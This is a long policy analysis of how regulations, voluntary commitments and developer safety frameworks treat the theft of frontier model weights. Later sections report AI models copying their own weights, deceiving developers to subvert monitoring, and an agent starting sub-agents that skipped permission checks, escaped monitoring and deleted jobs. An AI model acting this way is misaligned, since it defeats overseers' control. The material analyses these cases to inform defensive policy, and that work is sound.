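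In an example with invented numbers, a developer accepts up to one unit of expected harm a year from theft. A model that would do half a unit of harm if stolen is acceptable even if theft is certain, so its acceptability does not rely on confidentiality. A model that would do 20 units is acceptable only if the yearly chance of theft is 5 per cent or less. At 1,000 units the limit falls to 0.1 per cent, and no developer has publicly shown that it could keep the chance of theft by a determined state that low. For the most dangerous models, a theft-weighted rule can come close to a theft-assumed one in practice.

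The condition applies to development as well as release, so the developer has to rely on a forecast. NIST acknowledges that dangerous capabilities are hard to predict, and suggests testing more often during training if the forecast is uncertain. If a model turns out more capable than expected, its weights are already on the developer's servers, and halting development does not protect them. For models that pose severe enough risk, NIST suggests logging what employees do with them and requiring several employees to access them together. These measures would help against insiders, but much less against a state that has broken into the network.

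NIST also sets no required level of security and names no class of attacker the developer must be able to stop. The developer should maintain security "to the extent possible" and decides for itself what is sufficient. Several events of 2026 look like they should prompt a developer to reconsider, including the break-in at OpenAI in September and the UK AI Security Institute's hacking results in December. But a company could reply that it had already allowed for such attackers, and nobody is responsible for checking.

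### Testing at each level of access

In Practice 4.2, on red-teaming safeguards, NIST recommends considering every level of access an attacker might have, from an ordinary API account to "direct access to the code and parameters that define the model". The developer should then work out the lowest level at which the red team reaches its goal, and consider testing the model with and without its safeguards.

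Although NIST does not connect this practice with the condition on secrecy, the results would show fairly well whether the condition applies:

- If the team succeeds through an ordinary account, the filters are inadequate and *R* is already too high.
- If it succeeds only with the weights, the model's safety depends on keeping them secret.
- If it fails even with the weights, theft probably adds little risk, at least from attackers no more capable than the team.

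A company's team will rarely be as capable as a state, but NIST suggests giving the team extra access or dividing a complex task into pieces to make up some of the difference. Its advice on capability tests is firmer. Practice 4.1 recommends that evaluators get the best performance they can from the model, including by fine-tuning it, and allow for any gap between their effort and what an attacker could manage.

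Taken together, these practices amount to a safeguards-off evaluation, although the most relevant recommendations only ask developers to "consider" it.

A developer could follow Practices 5.2 and 5.3 closely when deciding whether to release a model and still record a low residual risk that leaves out theft. Practice 5.2 recommends assessing residual risk by looking at the developer's planned deployments, including how many people would get access and at what level, and theft is not a planned deployment. Practice 5.3 suggests a margin of safety for attackers who learn new ways to misuse the model or get round its safeguards, but it does not mention attackers who steal the model.

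NIST asks developers to consider all seven objectives "holistically", which supports using the estimate from Practice 3.1 in the release decision. An explicit recommendation to do so would be better, because the people who approve a release may not be the ones who assessed the training cluster's security a year earlier.

### How the draft changed

The July 2024 version put theft more plainly.

| | July 2024 draft | January 2025 draft |
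|---|---|---|
| Title of Objective 3 | Manage the risks of model theft | Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary) |
| Starting question | How could people misuse the model if malicious actors got hold of it? | How might malicious actors use the model to cause harm? |
| Estimate of theft risk | Combine forecast capabilities with the probability of theft | Decide whether unauthorised access would increase misuse risk and, if so, estimate the risk |
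| When to adjust or halt development | Until theft risk is within thresholds the developer has defined | When the developer learns that the risk has increased, until it is adequately managed |
| Testing | Assess what an attacker with the weights could achieve; consider each level of access | Consider each level of access; consider testing without safeguards |

In the July version, NIST told developers to work out the overall risk from theft before developing a model. They were to combine the model's expected capabilities with "an estimate of the probability of model theft", which is very close to calculating *p* × *H*. NIST also told them to set a threshold of unacceptable risk for each threat profile. In the January version, NIST still expects developers to assess the probability of unauthorised access, but it dropped the instruction to define thresholds and refers more loosely to the organisation's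 "risk tolerances".

The January version adds recommendations that two people approve sensitive actions and that cloud companies help protect the weights they host, in proportion to the misuse risk. The recommendation for cloud companies is an improvement because many developers store their weights on other companies' computers.

It is not clear why NIST softened the wording on theft. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which announced the January draft, credits comments from more than 70 experts and lists five main changes, none about theft. One change was meant to make the guideline more useful to developers of open-weight models. That may explain the words "if necessary" in the new title, because a developer that publishes its weights doesn't need to protect them from theft.

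GovAI commented to NIST on the July draft. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, commented on the January draft in March 2025 and offered material from its work on malicious use, AI in cybersecurity and failures of compliance. NIST could act on the 2025 comments only in a later version.

### Still a draft

NIST does not seem to have published a final version of AI 800-1. Comments on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025. A March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) describes the guide as an active initiative and a voluntary framework. But the update gives that status as of August 2025, so it is weak evidence that anyone is still working on the text.

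NIST drafted the guideline partly under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked five days after the January draft came out. AGORA, a database of AI policy, lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. But NIST also relied on the National AI Initiative Act, a statute that did not depend on the order, so NIST could still finish the guideline.

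The revoked order told the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report who held the weights and what "physical and cybersecurity measures" protected them. These reports would have given the government some evidence about *p* for each leading developer.

The NIST centre that inherited this work has since turned to other documents, including a November 2026 draft on measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model helps someone carry out a task. It invited comments on the draft until 22 February (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.) Better measurements of uplift would help developers estimate *H*, but not *p*.

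### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must each publish a safety framework and comply with it.

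The framework must describe how the company approaches cybersecurity practices to "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The Act sets no minimum level of security, so a company that described modest defences and kept them in place would meet this part of the law, even if a competent criminal gang could get past them.

The Act does not explicitly require developers to assess theft. The best argument that it does so indirectly rests on its definition of catastrophic risk, which is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. One such kind is expert-level help with a biological weapon. Storing a model does little harm by itself,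 so the word "storage" suggests that the legislature had theft or escape in mind. The framework must describe how the company assesses whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk and how it applies mitigations. A company that took this definition seriously would consider what could happen if someone stole the stored weights.

That would be a theft-weighted assessment at most, because only foreseeable and material risks count. The Act does not require a company to evaluate a model with its safeguards off, though the company could hardly judge the model's capabilities properly without doing so.

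Another provision, which may matter more in court, bars developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, although the Act protects statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. If a company announced that its filters make the risk from a model negligible while its own security staff were warning that a state could probably steal the weights, the announcement might well be misleading, because it would omit that the claim holds only if the weights are not stolen. Companies therefore have a reason to mention theft when they claim that a closed model is safe, or at least to word such claims carefully. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation.

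California's rules on reporting incidents are narrow. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration, counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied a leading model and nobody was hurt, the 15-day rule would not normally apply to the theft itself, and a report made after somebody was hurt could do little about the copy.

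The rule might more easily cover a model that copied its own weights. The Act separately covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This provision doesn't require an injury. California may therefore learn of an AI system's attempted escape before it learns of a successful theft by spies.

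### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began with stronger rules. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to have security protections to reduce the risk of unauthorised access leading to critical harm, "including by sophisticated actors", most obviously nation states. It also prohibited a developer from releasing a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm".

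Under that version, developers would have had to report the "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of weights within 72 hours. A theft would have counted even if it injured no one, as long as it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The theft of a model with serious biological or hacking abilities would almost certainly have qualified.

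Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law more closely. The amended Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, keeps the 72-hour deadline but drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases. It creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, and penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act largely adopts California's definitions, so a theft that has hurt nobody probably does not have to be reported in New York either.

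The amended Act requires about the same as SB 53 on assessing theft. Companies must describe how they secure weights and how they assess catastrophic risk, and a careful company would consider theft when assessing that risk. The June 2025 version would have made theft much harder to leave out, because a developer could not have shown that releasing a model was reasonable without some assessment of what sophisticated thieves might do with it.

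### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The commitments are voluntary, but many developers wrote or revised their safety frameworks to meet them.

The companies promised to invest in cybersecurity and protection against insiders to guard "proprietary and unreleased model weights". They also promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and to explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds. The text gives "robust security controls for unreleased model weights" as an example of a mitigation that does this.

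That example supports the view that risk assessments must account for theft, since securing the weights helps keep a risk below its threshold only if theft could push it above. The companies also agreed to develop or deploy models only if they judge that residual risks would stay below the thresholds and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". A company that could not secure a sufficiently dangerous model would therefore have to stop developing or deploying it. This condition is much the same as NIST's, but the companies have publicly promised to meet it.

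However, the commitments only require risk assessments to consider a model's capabilities, its context, and how well mitigations reduce the risks of "foreseeable use and misuse". A company could read that phrase as covering only what customers do with the model, and treat theft as a matter for its security department. Each company also sets its own thresholds, and no regulator decides whether it has met the commitments.

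### British guidance

The UK has no law that requires developers of leading models to assess theft. Its guidance deals with security and safeguards in separate documents, and neither kind usually covers what a stolen model could do.

The National Cyber Security Centre published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* in November 2023 with the American agency CISA and partners in other countries. The guidelines warn that attackers can reconstruct what a model does by querying it or "by acquiring model weights", and recommend standard security measures to protect models. They also say that developers analysing threats to a system should consider the effects on users, organisations and wider society "if an AI component is compromised or behaves unexpectedly".

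This comes fairly close to a question about *H*. Stealing the weights compromises the model, and the effects on society would include whatever a weapons programme or a hacking group did with it. But the guidelines cover all AI systems, including simple ones such as spam filters, and contain no advice on assessing a model whose main danger is what a thief could do with it. Most developers would probably think first about stolen customer data and disrupted services.

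The British government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, from January 2025, is more specific about who should do what. It is also voluntary, although its central provisions use the word "shall". Developers shall analyse threats to their systems, manage the risks, and identify appropriate measures to "secure APIs, models, data, and training and processing pipelines". A developer following the code would need to consider theft as a threat to its own system. The code does not cover whether the developer should then reconsider releasing the model.

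Under the AI Security Institute's principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse, published in February 2025, a developer first sets out what its safeguards should prevent and which attackers they must withstand. It then describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, and plans how to keep checking them after release. This is a good way to measure *R*. The evaluation could also cover theft if the developer listed a thief among the attackers, but the developer would then have to admit that most of its safeguards fail against a thief. A developer that lists only people using its interface can produce a thorough evaluation that doesn't cover stolen weights.

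British guidance therefore supports theft-weighted assessment only if someone puts the two sets of documents together. Neither set asks a developer to assume theft.

### American federal policy in 2026

The 2026 federal document that deals most directly with weights is about theft by the model itself. After that summer's escapes, NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents. It recommends finding and restricting the ways an agent could persist on a system or communicate without permission, with particular attention to "channels for creating copies of SI model weights".

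Companies should also limit each agent's access to what its task requires, send any network traffic through a monitored gateway, and be able to cut an agent off quickly. They should design security controls with the expectation that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". This resembles assuming that the weights could be stolen, since companies should plan for their defences to prove inadequate. But the guidance covers how to design defences in layers, and doesn't call for companies to assess whether the risk would be acceptable if every layer failed and the weights got out.

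The practices cover "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take. If an outsider manipulates an agent with hidden instructions, NIST, NSA and CISA treat its actions as instructed, so those actions would not count as the main cause of a control incident. If an outsider used a company's own agent to steal its weights, the theft would mostly fall under ordinary cybersecurity guidance. The distinction may help investigators, but it makes little difference to *H*, because stolen weights are equally dangerous whether or not someone told the agent to steal them.

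President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Government testers with that access could learn a good deal about what a stolen model might do. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the testers also ask how well the company protects the weights, because as of early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported.

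In September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the president at the White House that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

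The accord's most useful effect may still be to come, because weight security would fit naturally under its standards for internal controls. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If those standards cover access to weights, and the auditors can examine a company's systems, the auditors could supply the inside evidence about *p* that outside reviewers lack. If the standards deal mainly with committees and reporting lines, the accord will add little on theft.

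Congress has gone further for AI that the military buys. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 directs the Defense Department to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security requirements for such AI, and the framework must address theft, among other risks. The department would apply the requirements through its contracts, so a developer that wanted the business might have to prove more about its security than it would under any of the voluntary documents. But the section is about protecting the technology and does not require a company to reassess a commercial release in light of what a thief could do.

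In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued an export rule that would have required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, that it was rescinding the rule.

The table sets these measures beside the EU Code.

| Instrument | Legal force | Duty to protect weights | Duty to assess theft |
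|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Yes, against at least non-state attackers and insiders | Theft-weighted, on the better reading; safeguards-off evaluation |
| NIST AI 800-1, January 2025 draft | Voluntary draft | Recommended, in proportion to the risk | Theft-weighted; safeguards-off testing suggested |
| SB 53 (California) | Binding on large developers | Must publish and follow an approach; no minimum level | Not explicit; theft-weighted at most |
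| RAISE Act (New York), as amended | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California |
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary public promise | Yes; no minimum level | Theft-weighted by implication |
| UK security guidance | Voluntary | Recommended | General threat analysis, including the effects of a compromise |
| UK principles for evaluating safeguards | Voluntary | Outside their main subject | Only if the developer lists a thief among the attackers |
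| NIST, NSA and CISA practices, October 2026 | Voluntary | Restrict ways for agents to copy weights | No explicit duty to judge the risk after a theft |
| Executive order, June 2026 | Voluntary framework | Framework details not public | Framework details not public |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | Depends on standards due by 31 January 2027 | Depends on the same standards |
| Defense authorisation act, section 1513 | Binding on the Defense Department, which applies it through contracts | Yes, for AI the department buys | Theft is a risk the security framework must address |

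## How developers' own safety frameworks and risk reports treat theft

Most of the rules described so far let developers decide how to assess their own models, so much depends on each company's safety framework. Under these frameworks, developers generally test what a model can do before counting its safeguards. The frameworks also call for stronger weight security as models become more dangerous, but they are less clear about what should happen if that security falls short. Anthropic has set out what a developer should be able to show about theft, but since February 2026 it has not promised to meet that standard regardless of what its competitors do.

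### The common design

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies as they stood in December 2025. Eleven of them cover weight security, and nine set capability thresholds. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The developer describes how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon.
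2. It sets a threshold, the level of capability at which this becomes a serious danger.
3. It tests whether the model has reached the threshold.
4. If so, it adds safeguards against misuse and protects the weights more strongly.

The third step is often to evaluate the model without its safeguards. Google DeepMind defines its thresholds as levels at which a model may be dangerous "absent mitigation measures". OpenAI has reported how close its models, without safeguards, came to helping novices with biological weapons. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the version METR reviewed, tests typically use a model before safety measures have changed it. Developers take safeguards into account at the end, when they decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

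METR found that only seven of the twelve frameworks committed to drawing out a model's full capabilities, and xAI's was not one of them. Microsoft's framework gives its lowest weapons-risk rating to a model that "does not respond" to questions about developing and delivering an attack. Read literally, this wording would let a model earn the rating by refusing to answer, and a thief can train refusals away. But Microsoft's framework is one of the seven, so its testers presumably wouldn't stop at a refusal.

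In the fourth step, safeguards lower the formula's *R* and security lowers its *p*. But a developer can follow all four steps without estimating *p*. It only has to decide which attackers its security should stop, as under the EU Code's Security Goal.

### When the safeguards are ready but the security is not

As written, most of the leading frameworks would require a company to hold back a model if its security team thought a criminal gang could probably steal the weights, even if the company's classifiers worked well.

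| Framework | Weight security after a model crosses a threshold | If protection is inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (as of December 2025) | "Appropriate" controls during development, from the "High" threshold up | No deployment until the risks are sufficiently minimised |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (as of December 2025) | Required in some form | Sets conditions for halting deployment and development |
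| Meta, version 2 | Tighter control of access to the weights, to prevent tampering or exfiltration | No deployment until the risk is down to "moderate or lower" |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | At least its existing "ASL-3" protections | No unconditional promise to stop |

OpenAI's rule has the most useful timing. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before deployment, but it needs security controls during development. This makes sense because a thief can take a model before its release. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it can meaningfully help someone with basic training create a known threat. In the example, a gang could beat the defences, so OpenAI would already be breaking its own rule during training unless it considered those defences "appropriate".

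Meta requires the security measures for a model's threshold to be in place before anyone considers deploying the model. But its table of thresholds doesn't specify a RAND level or the class of attacker those measures must stop, so it is unclear how strong "heightened access controls" must be. Oddly, the controls must prevent exfiltration of models in the "high" tier, but for the more dangerous "critical" tier they must do so only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Meta adds, however, that a critical model may need such tight limits on access to its weights that active development could not continue. Meta would then proceed only after reducing the risk to moderate or lower.

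Meta gives theft less prominence in its account of how harm happens. It expects cyber, chemical and biological catastrophes to come mainly from people misusing models it has deployed, whether closed or open-weight. It tests each model with the tools available in the proposed deployment, but a thief could go further by retraining the model. Meta also considers how a model's capabilities might be enhanced, which could cover some of what a thief could do. Its published reports on each model must include an overview of how Meta protects the weights from outsiders and insiders.

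Meta's new framework is stricter than the old one in one way and more lenient in another. The old test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. The new test is generally whether it would "substantially contribute" to one, which is easier to meet, so it covers more models. But in the old version, Meta plainly promised to stop developing a critical model whose risk it could not mitigate, while the new version allows development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels".

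### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic used to have a similar rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safety and security measures that keep the risk acceptable. Because the policy required both kinds of measures, good classifiers would not have made up for weak security. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company would pause if it could not put adequate measures in place in time.

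But the same version, which took effect in May 2025, also narrowed what counted as adequate security. The company's ASL-3 standard (the name comes from "AI Safety Level") had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two reasons:

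- For weapons, the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. A jailbreak that worked on every request was more likely to cause this than a theft, and few employees were capable of stealing the model anyway.
- For AI that automates AI research, the main worry was a model sabotaging work inside the company, which generally does not depend on anyone stealing the weights.

The first reason is weaker than it looks, because an employee who posted the weights online would also give large numbers of people a model without safeguards. The risk also isn't necessarily small just because few employees could steal the weights. If 50 people could steal them and each had a 1 in 5,000 chance of doing so in a given year (both numbers are invented), the chance of a theft would be about 1 per cent a year. That might be acceptable for a model that could do only limited harm, but it would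 be hard to justify for one that could help cause a pandemic.

The larger change came in version 3.0, a complete rewrite that took effect in February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that if one company paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might end up less safe.

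This argument is reasonable when rival models are about as capable as Anthropic's. If a rival guards its model poorly, a thief can steal that one instead, and strong security at Anthropic changes little. The argument is much less convincing when Anthropic's model is the most capable, because a thief could then get something from Anthropic that no rival has, so the rivals' poor security would not justify poor security at Anthropic.

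The current policy partly reflects this. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with a highly capable model can make such an argument, Anthropic promises to match their protections, delaying if necessary. But "highly capable" means able to automate AI research enough to dramatically speed up progress, so a model could be the best in the world at biology without triggering either promise. In other cases, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

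### What Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to show

Anthropic recommends that, at each of the thresholds below, developers across the industry make a strong argument that certain people will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the product or by stealing the weights.

| What the model can do | Whose theft the argument must cover | Recommended security | Anthropic's own plan |
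|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and fairly small teams | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Keep or improve ASL-3; expects to meet the recommendation |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Threat actors in general, even well-resourced ones | Roughly RAND level 4, depending on the strongest plausible attackers | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses |
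| Automate or dramatically speed up top-tier research | Any user or team, including those backed by leading states | Roughly RAND level 4, with controls on insiders up to the chief executive | Research projects on "unprecedented" security; no guarantee |

This theft-weighted standard is harder to meet than a list of security controls, because the developer has to defend a conclusion about harm.

The recommended security would not fully protect against the attackers in the last row. RAND does not expect level 4 to stop a state's top-priority operations, and a state might well give top priority to stealing a model that could automate weapons research. Anthropic answers that security should be calibrated to the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, so states inside one would not have to treat each other as threats. Until such a regime exists, more than level 4 seems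 necessary by this reasoning.

The last two columns show how far Anthropic's plans fall short of its recommendations. The company expects to meet the standard for known weapons but does not forecast meeting the one for new weapons. Anthropic (2026) reported in April that it had started its ambitious security research projects and was replacing the goal of starting them with more detailed goals. Those projects may eventually produce defences against states, but they do not protect a model already on sale.

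The recommended level of security therefore depends heavily on which row a model belongs in. Anthropic concluded in June that Fable 5 fell short of the threshold for new weapons. If it had concluded the opposite, its own recommendation would have been security roughly at RAND level 4. Anthropic has not reached that level, according to the reviews reported by the *Financial Times*.

Anthropic had revised that threshold on 26 May, shortly before it released Fable 5, saying that the change better tracked "the threat model of concern". The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worries that the new wording covers only a model's ability to replace scarce experts and neglects other ways it might help. A comparable threshold in the 2025 policy applied to models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme that already had expert teams. A model could do that without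 replacing a world-leading specialist, and such a programme might plausibly buy or steal the weights. More broadly, thezvi thinks a company should need very strong reasons to loosen a threshold when a decision is pending. That seems right, although the timing does not prove that Anthropic moved the threshold to suit Fable 5.

### The August 2026 risk report

Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report must analyse the risk that remains after mitigations and explain whether the benefits justify it. The second report, published on 14 August, is 186 pages long and covers the company's models as of 15 July.

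Anthropic rated all four risks it covers "low": known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) notes that the company considered these risks higher than it had in its previous report. Anthropic raised its rating for misaligned AI from "very low" after a series of cybersecurity incidents.

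Anthropic's concession about sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers, mentioned earlier, comes from the appendix on weight security. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account on ai.rud.is, Anthropic designed its ASL-3 protections to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, and treats those stronger attackers as out of scope. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the higher standard needed to stop them.

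The admission is candid and fits the other evidence on weight security. The comparison with other developers is less useful, because Anthropic cannot know its rivals' defences in detail, and even if it is right about them, a shared weakness does not make any one company's weights safer.

Anthropic does not claim it can stop capable states from stealing its model weights, so its "low" rating for new weapons must depend on something other than security. In the Fable 5 System Card, the rating depended mainly on Anthropic's view that states were not prioritising such a theft. The blogger's account of the appendix mentions no probability of theft, so an outsider cannot tell how much the rating would change if that view proved wrong.

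The appendix also gives reasons to think the chance of theft will rise. As ai.rud.is summarises them:

- New computing capacity keeps coming online at providers whose security varies in quality, which gives attackers more places to try.
- AI capabilities are improving faster than defences.
- Other ways of getting at a model's abilities are becoming harder, so stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

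The last of these complicates the formula, in which better filters lower *R* but do not change *p*. Tighter customer checks and defences against distillation may raise *p* by pushing determined attackers towards theft. These measures are probably still worth having, because most people who would misuse a model could never steal one. But a developer that improves its filters should also consider whether this makes its weights a more attractive target.

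### The controls and their redacted caveats

When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections, it described more than 100 security controls and singled out one as particularly suited to protecting weights, a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The August report lists ten controls, including that limit, two-person approval for access to weights, and a rule that only approved software may run. Privileged users of cloud accounts must also prove their identity again every hour.

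These measures are sensible against the attackers in scope, and some would also slow down a state. However, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which six. The secrecy is understandable, but readers cannot tell whether, for example, the speed limit covers every copy of the weights or only most of them.

An outside reviewer with the unredacted report could judge this. Anthropic requires such a review only when a report is heavily redacted and also covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated research. Redactions about weight security don't trigger a review on their own, even if the model could help make biological weapons. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, can also ask for a review, but thezvi reports that it didn't for the August report.

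In July, Anthropic also narrowed the group of employees who must see the unredacted version from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. It explained that some information might be too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew. The change probably lowers the risk from insiders a little, but it also means fewer colleagues can challenge the company's reasoning.

### Unrated risks and unreleased models

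Anthropic does not include cyberattacks among the four risks it rates. The blogger thezvi finds this odd but understands the argument that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough by themselves. The omission is serious for assessing theft, because hacking is where public evidence most clearly shows that a stolen closed model would give a thief abilities that open-weight models lack. In July, British and American government testers found the best closed models far ahead of the open-weight Kimi K3 at hacking. According to ai.rud.is, another open-weight model, GLM 5.3, is as capable as Mythos 5, which would leave a thief little to gain, but the site gives no test results to support this.

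The most capable model a thief could steal may be one that customers cannot use. The August report covers "Model 2", which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Axios quotes Anthropic describing it as one of many exploratory versions that the company trains without intending to release. According to thezvi, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent.

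Under Anthropic's policy, an unreleased model has to appear in a risk report only if it poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models. Greater ability in biology does not require a model's inclusion until it is released. That makes sense for *R*, since customers cannot misuse a model that is not on sale, but it does not account for someone stealing the unreleased model and misusing it.

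### When the thief is the model itself

Anthropic gives more attention to a model copying its own weights, one of eight routes to catastrophe the company considers under misaligned AI. According to thezvi's summary, Anthropic argues that current models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, so the company would probably notice an attempt and could probably limit the harm if one succeeded.

The blogger thezvi is not convinced that an escape would be noticed, pointing out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, three of which led to the hacking of real websites, and that the company noticed this only when it searched transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure. The blogger also sees no reason to assume that an escape by Model 2 would not be quite bad.

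Incidents in the report itself support the doubts about whether Anthropic would notice a theft. In one, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks and that automated monitoring did not cover. Anthropic found out because one agent deleted many jobs, according to ai.rud.is. An agent that only read a file would have left no such trace. The company has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still does not cover all employees and all use of sensitive clusters.

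Detection was also slow when contractors exploited a flaw to get a key to several models, including Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web, the route stayed open for several weeks until an outside tip alerted Anthropic, which then shut the contractors out within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights, but neither incident gives an assessor much reason to assume that a theft would be detected quickly.

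### What outside reviewers have examined

METR has examined parts of Anthropic's case using nonpublic material. In the section on automated research in its first risk report, from February, Anthropic concluded that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) finds that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. A METR researcher also spent three weeks in February and March attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed.

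Neither exercise tested whether someone could steal the weights, but the review of the February report shows that a careful reader with extra access can reject a reassuring rating. Anthropic's judgement about theft depends on evidence that is at least as hard for outsiders to see, including what its security team knows about its defences and what it believes states want.

Anthropic's critics also give it credit for disclosure. The blogger thezvi was at first sceptical of the risk reports but now values them, because the company disclosed alarming incidents that it did not have to reveal. Much of the case against Anthropic's reasoning comes from its own admissions, so a developer could make itself harder to criticise by publishing less, without becoming any safer.

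## Should a risk assessment assume theft? The arguments and the arithmetic

Anthropic conceded that a determined state might well steal Fable 5, but rated the risk from the model "low" because it did not think states were making this a priority. An assessment that assumed theft could not rely on that judgement. Whether that would be an improvement depends partly on quantities that people on both sides rarely write down, so this section starts with some arithmetic.

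### A worked example

The formula used so far has a single thief. But criminals and states differ in how likely they are to steal the weights and in what they would do with them, so it is better to count each class of attacker separately:

total expected harm = *R* + the sum, over attacker classes, of (*p* × *H*)

Each class now has its own *p*, measured per year, and its own *H*, which includes harm done by anyone who later gets the weights from the thief.

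In this example, the closed model is imaginary and all the numbers are invented. A "unit" could be any measure of harm, such as expected deaths. For simplicity, a stolen copy stays ahead of freely available models for one year.

- Guarded use does 1 unit of harm a year.
- If anyone could download the weights, that would add 30 units.
- Criminals have a 1 per cent chance of stealing the weights, and would publish them. This contributes 1% × 30 = 0.3.
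- A state has a 10 per cent chance. It would do 4 units of harm itself, and one time in five the weights would leak from the state to the public, which adds another 6 on average. This contributes 10% × 10 = 1.0.

The total, weighted by the chance of theft, is 2.3 units. A developer that ignored theft would report 1 unit, and one that assumed theft and treated the model as public would report 31. A developer that accepts at most 5 units could release the model based on the weighted total, but not if it assumed theft.

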